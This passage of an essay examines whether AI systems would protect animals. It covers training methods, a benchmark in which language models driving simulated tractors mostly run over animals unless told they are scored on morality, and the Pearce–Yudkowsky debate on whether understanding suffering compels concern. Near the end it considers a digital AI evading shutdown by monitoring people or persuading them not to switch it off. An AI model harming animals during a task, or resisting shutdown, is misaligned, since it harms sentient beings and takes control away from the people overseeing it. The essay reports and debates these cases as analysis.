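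### What developers do now

Developers don't work out what people would want after thinking about animals for a long time. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. So even someone who trusts idealised humans to protect animals has no particular reason to trust a model that has learned from ordinary people's ratings.

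Developers also train models on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the welfare of animals and other sentient beings among the many values Claude should weigh. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses. Anthropic wants Claude to be a "genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", and hopes not to bind it to the company's own moral mistakes. This is a little like CEV, but there is no procedure for working out what wiser people would want. Anthropic also tells Claude not to moralise unless asked for ethical guidance, so Claude would presumably give a user a roast pork recipe without raising animal welfare.

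OpenAI puts more weight on who gives the instructions. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality "at a very broad level". That is a sensible worry about a company's power, but the instructions still come from people.

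Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as a user's praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of them speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur more often than meat (49% against 28%), which roughly matches Western opinion.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) later tested what models do. Nine language models each ran a pair of tractors harvesting corn on a simulated farm over 30 shifts. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel. Each tractor had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything. Hitting a rock used 10 units, and the models almost never hit one, so they understood the controls.

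One version of the instructions said that the shift would also be scored on "morality", without defining it. With that version, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 3 animals in 712 encounters (0.4%), while GPT-4o mini drove over 162 in 164 (98.8%). When Brazilek and colleagues removed the morality line, all six reasoning models they could compare drove over more than 84% of the animals, and Terra drove over every one.

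| Model | Animals driven over, with the morality line | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Even with the morality line, adding four bullet points about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18%. The farm is only a game, and a model that ignores unscored animals may be taking its instructions literally. But a real employer's instructions would probably also be mostly about the job.

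All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. Boars fared worse than pigs, although they can presumably suffer about as much. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spared farm animals partly because, unlike wild animals, they are worth money to somebody.

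## Whether a mind that understood suffering would have to care about it

Every way of protecting animals discussed so far depends on somebody giving the AI concern for them, through its goals, its instructions or the people whose wishes it follows. Pearce's second argument is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would not need to be given this concern. It would spare the boar in front of the tractor because it would know what being run over is like for the boar.

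The argument concerns full-spectrum superintelligence, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A full-spectrum superintelligence would accurately represent how things feel from every point of view.
2. Nobody can accurately represent agony without being moved to stop it.
3. So a mind that is indifferent to agony has failed to understand something.

If Pearce is right, the orthogonality thesis is false of such minds, because understanding would limit what they could want.

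If your hand is in a fire, you pull it out without checking whether avoiding burns is one of your goals, because the pain is motive enough. Pearce thinks another creature's pain would move you in the same way if you grasped it as fully, and that it usually doesn't because you have only a faint idea of it.

Pearce's real-life model, in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel touches they see on others. If you cut yourself in front of someone with the condition, she may feel a stab as sharp as yours. Pearce thinks this makes deliberate cruelty practically impossible for her, and he imagines a superintelligence with the same ability extended to all minds.

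Pearce considers a counterexample, the sociopath who knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care. He replies that a mind can represent suffering to different degrees. The sociopath knows *that* his victim is in pain, much as a man blind from birth knows that tomatoes are red. Pearce adds that we may all be "quasi-sociopaths" by posthuman standards.

### Jane and the cow

Pearce defended this argument in 2013 on the forum LessWrong, in the comments under *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), an introduction to rational choice. To explain one rule, the FAQ describes a diner called Jane who is choosing between hamburger and monkfish. The monkfish will be wonderful if the chef is good and terrible if not, while the hamburger will be edible either way. Jane therefore has no reason to order nothing, since the hamburger is always better than going hungry, but the example does not consider the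 cow's preferences.

Replying to a commenter called Larks, Pearce compared Jane with Jill, who weighs other creatures' preferences as well as her own before she acts. He thought Jane was making the mistake of perspective he had described elsewhere. That mistake may help to spread genes, but he saw no reason to build a theory of rationality around it.

Yudkowsky answered that Jane doesn't have to believe anything false. Being rational, in his sense, means working out what the world is like and picking the action that best serves your goal, whatever that goal is. Jane can know all about the cow and correctly calculate how to eat as many burgers as possible. A perfect altruist would reason in mostly the same way towards a different goal.

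Pearce replied that Jane does not model the world accurately, because that would mean "grasping and impartially weighing all its first-person perspectives". He granted that most people would call her selfish rather than mistaken, but said this was the very point in dispute. His reply conflates grasping the cow's perspective, which is a kind of knowledge, with weighing it impartially, which is a way of deciding what to do. Yudkowsky could agree that a perfect model of the world includes the cow's terror and still deny that the model determines how much the terror should count.

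Yudkowsky then argued that a paperclip maximiser would know the secrets of your heart if it needed them to persuade you of something. It could know exactly why pain compels the cow and remain unmoved, because the cow's pain is not part of its goals. "It's not a future paperclip," he wrote. He added that he knows exactly why the villain of his own novel wants to kill people, yet he has no wish to kill anyone himself. The novel is the weaker example, because Pearce can reply that Yudkowsky has only imagined the villain's urges.

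Pearce doubted that two minds could share all the facts, including the facts about how everything feels, and still disagree. He compared such a disagreement to "two mirror-touch synaesthetes having a fist fight", in which every punch would hurt the person who threw it. Another commenter objected that two minds can share perceptions without sharing motives. If two synaesthetic parents each had a sick child and there was only one dose of medicine, they might fight over it even though each would feel the other's fear and bruises.

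Pearce also conceded that if a shortage of paperclips caused the machine superhuman anguish, it would be entitled to put its anguish ahead of "mere human despair". So even a mind that weighed every perspective fairly might turn us into paperclips if the shortage made it suffer enough. Pearce asked whether a superintelligence that understood both Jane and the cow could still side with Jane, and answered, "I don't know".

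### Cow Satan and the burning ants

A commenter called Kyre tried to describe a mind that Pearce thinks impossible. "Cow Satan" has studied the slaughter of cows for centuries and has virtually experienced being slaughtered. It understands a cow's wish to live better than any cow does, and gives that wish a weight of zero. Pearce replied that Cow Satan could not exist because its description contained a hidden contradiction, but he didn't derive the contradiction. He pointed again to the synaesthetes and asked why they don't wantonly harm each other, but their behaviour is evidence about humans with a particular condition. Kyre had already allowed that perfect knowledge might make every human kind to cows, but that would be a prediction about human psychology and would not make Jane's order irrational.

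Another commenter, notsonewuser, offered himself as a counterexample. He had burned ants with a magnifying glass and enjoyed it, partly because he knew they were suffering. He said no third-person fact would change his mind. He accepted that somebody could rewire his brain to feel empathy for ants, but he didn't want that.

Pearce's answer is the best part of his case. He said notsonewuser was misrepresenting the ants, because opioids in notsonewuser's brain were adding pleasure to his picture of their panic. He compared this with stimulating a spot in the brain that makes everything seem hilarious. A patient in that state might laugh while her child drowned, but nobody would say she had noticed something funny about drowning. If ants feel panic, their experience is nothing like the fun of watching them.

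Much ordinary indifference to animals probably works this way. People who eat bacon seldom picture the pig in its crate, and some stop eating it when they do. But a clear-headed sadist would know that the ants' experience was horrible and enjoy it for that reason.

### Wanting and liking

Yudkowsky offered an explanation for why Pearce finds the argument so convincing. In his account, when something makes you happy, your brain stores the information that you should pursue it, and you experience this as a quality of the happiness itself, as if it were desirable to anybody. If you then imagine another mind that fully understands happiness, you use your own brain to do it. Happiness compels your brain, so the imagined mind seems compelled too. Yudkowsky said he had shared this confusion until 2003. He had read Pearce at 16 and described himself as a former "Pearcean".

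Pearce challenged the link between happiness and motivation. He had heard that heroin gives bliss without desire. He also said that knocking out the brain's dopamine system and applying opioids to its "hedonic hotspots" would produce bliss without motivation. Doing roughly the reverse would produce desire without pleasure. On this view, wanting and liking are separate systems, so happiness can't just be a record of what you want.

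Yudkowsky admitted that he was reaching the limits of what he could say confidently. He suggested that heroin's bliss still creates a desire when the user later remembers it. He also thought that a "superBuddhist" who had lost all capacity for desire could not be happy, and that we suppose otherwise only because we imagine the state with minds that still want things.

The brain chemistry does count against Yudkowsky's explanation, at least in its simplest form, but it counts more against Pearce's argument. If a mind can feel bliss without wanting it to continue, perhaps a mind can feel agony without wanting it to stop, and then the second step of his argument fails. A commenter mentioned a case of this kind from the philosopher David Lewis, "mad pain", which feels like ordinary pain but has none of its usual effects on behaviour. Pearce could reply that it wouldn't be pain at all unless the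 sufferer wanted it to stop. That would save the second step, but only by tying pain to motivation again.

### Modelling pain without feeling it

The same commenter proposed an intermediate position. Even if real pain always motivates whoever feels it, a machine might not have to feel a cow's pain to know every fact about it. The machine might represent the pain in some other form and still predict everything the cow would do. The commenter thought this was a question for philosophy of mind and computer science rather than ethics. A programmer would have to find out whether a model of a mind can leave out the feeling, or keep the feeling from affecting the system's choices.

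Someone else in the thread argued that a good enough model of a mind would have to feel. If part of the machine works exactly as the cow's mind does, and the cow feels pain, then that part feels pain too. But that part might not control the rest of the machine, which could use it to make predictions and go on making paperclips. Another participant doubted that the copy would suffer at all, since a simulation made of different material is not a physical duplicate.

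Pearce refused to treat understanding as the ability to predict. When ArisKatsaris complained that people were only disagreeing about the word, Pearce answered that someone who wants to know what it is like to be a bat wants to know how echolocation feels, and no table of predictions would satisfy them. This is plausible, and it supports his first step, that a mind that had never felt anything would lack knowledge of part of the world. But learning how echolocation feels would not make someone want to echolocate, so Pearce still has to show why learning how pain feels would make a mind care about it.

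### From being moved to weighing everyone equally

Even if Pearce is right that anyone who fully understands pain is moved by it, he still needs the premise that being moved leads to action, because a person can be moved by a cow's suffering and still eat beef.

Suppose Jane would get 5 units of enjoyment from a burger and 3 from a vegetable curry, and producing the burger would cause the cow a loss of 100. Let *w* be the weight Jane gives to the cow's interests compared with her own. The burger is then worth 5 − 100*w* to her and the curry is worth 3, so she orders the burger whenever *w* is below 0.02. If *w* is 0.01, the cow's death bothers her, but she still values the burger at 4 and the curry at 3. Pearce's argument from understanding gives him a *w* above zero, but he needs it to be above 0.02 for Jane to choose the curry, and equal to 1 for her to be impartial.

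Pearce can reply that a superintelligence would feel the cow's pain exactly as it feels its own, which would automatically bring *w* up to 1. But people don't always do what would stop their own pain, even when they feel all of it. A marathon runner keeps going because she cares about finishing. A mind that felt the cow's pain could also get rid of the feeling without helping the cow. It could stop modelling the cow, as a synaesthete can shut her eyes, or kill the cow quickly.

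Pearce's argument depends on the equal weighting he already uses when he compares the pig with the toddler, so anyone who rejects it there can reject it here too. Even impartial concern might not look like kindness to us. Pearce says a full-spectrum superintelligence couldn't "wantonly hurt you" but might rebuild your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel".

### The binding problem

All this applies only to minds that feel, and Pearce thinks digital computers never will. His reason is the binding problem, the question of how a brain's many separate processes combine into one experience. When you watch a red ball roll past, different groups of nerve cells respond to its colour, edges and movement, yet you see one ball. People with certain brain injuries lose part of this ability. Some can see only one object at a time and others can't see motion, and either condition might be fatal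 if they met a pride of lions.

Magnus Vinding, in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, reduces Pearce's argument to four steps, all of which Pearce accepts:

1. Your experience at any moment is unified.
2. Experience is not something added to the physical world. It is part of that world under another description.
3. So the physical state that is your mind must be unified too.
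4. Only a quantum coherent state, whose parts form a single physical whole, is unified in the right way.

A digital computer fails this test because its ones and zeros have to stay separate for a program to run. Pearce argues that even if each of them had a speck of experience, the specks would never combine into a single mind, however fast or complex the program became. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, he compares them to the people of China, who would not become one mind by holding hands.

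The last step is very speculative. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that the warmth and noise of a brain would destroy large coherent states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, apparently too soon for them to do useful work. Pearce answers that the brain runs through some 10¹³ of these states a second, like the frames of a film, while signals from the eyes select which ones occur. He calls this "little more than philosophical hand-waving", although he thinks future instruments could test it. He told Vinding that he hadn't derived the features of actual experience from quantum physics.

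Vinding points out that you can stop at the third step and still doubt that today's computers are conscious. But the third step can also be disputed. Vinding finds it hard to believe that lighthouses hundreds of kilometres apart could form a mind by flashing signals at each other. Someone who had never met an animal might find it just as hard to believe that 86 billion cells could form one by passing chemicals around. Pearce concludes that the cells must be doing something quantum. Many people who study the mind would conclude instead that separate parts can form a mind if they interact in the right way, in which case the argument doesn't rule out a digital mind.

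Pearce is less certain about other hardware. He accepts that a quantum computer might have experiences of some kind, but sees no more reason to expect it to feel pleasure and pain than to taste garlic. He worries more about artificial networks grown from living nerve cells, because he thinks some of them could suffer.

### What follows for digital AI

If Pearce is right that digital computers can't have experiences, his argument from understanding gives no protection against the AI that companies are building, as he acknowledges. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he imagines a digital "zombie", a machine with no experience, that "can't know or care". It might treat sentient beings well or badly. Its programmers could have it turn the world into utilitronium or into "dolorium", matter arranged for suffering, and it wouldn't understand the difference.

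So Pearce more or less accepts the orthogonality thesis for digital machines, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that a digital AI will treat pigs well only if somebody specifies that it should. A programmer can't rely on the machine becoming more intelligent, because it would never gain the one kind of understanding that Pearce thinks leads to concern. On this view, Moret is also mistaken about digital minds, since they would contain no conscious subject to consult.

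Another reason Pearce did not fear digital AI was that he thought it would be bad at dealing with people. In the same chapter, he argued that using language depends on reading other people's intentions, and that a rogue digital AI would be vulnerable to the "low cunning" of humans. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce adds that a human could switch the computer off at the mains. To prevent this, the AI would have to monitor and outwit people in real time, which he thinks would require computationally intractable predictions.

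These are claims about ability, and Pearce tended to make them together with claims about consciousness. Pearce (2012), in *Is Humanity Accelerating Towards… Apocalypse?*, asks why a bumble bee gets around its environment better than the Pentagon's most advanced robot. He answers that animals solve the binding problem, and he predicts that digital computers will never have unified minds. Engineers can reduce the bee's advantage over the robots of 2012 without making a robot feel anything, and even a robot that navigated better than any bee would not disprove his prediction about minds.

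By 2026, digital systems could do much of what Pearce associated with reading minds, such as holding long conversations and working out what a user wants from a few careless words. In January of that year, Pearce reported on HedWeb that a supporter had used a single prompt to generate a book promoting the abolition of suffering, *The Architecture of Light*. He called it "AI slopaganda", but expected that AI would soon write better advocacy than humans, himself included.

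This weakens Pearce's earlier reassurance. If a machine without experience can argue against suffering better than he can, it can probably also talk somebody out of switching it off. One LessWrong commenter imagined a paperclip maximiser that was useless with machinery but worked as a village therapist, solving people's problems in return for handmade paperclips. In 2013 this was a joke about what understanding people requires, but it now seems a better guide to digital AI than Pearce's picture of a machine that any cunning ape could fool.

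None of this affects his denial of digital consciousness. He points out that you can replay one of Kasparov's chess games perfectly from the written moves without learning what the pieces felt like to hold, or whether there were any pieces. Likewise, a system trained on human writing can produce a moving page about agony whether or not it has ever felt any. Nor is the page evidence that the system cares. *The Architecture of Light* argues for abolishing suffering because one of Pearce's supporters asked for it, and the system that wrote it would presumably defend factory farming if someone else asked.
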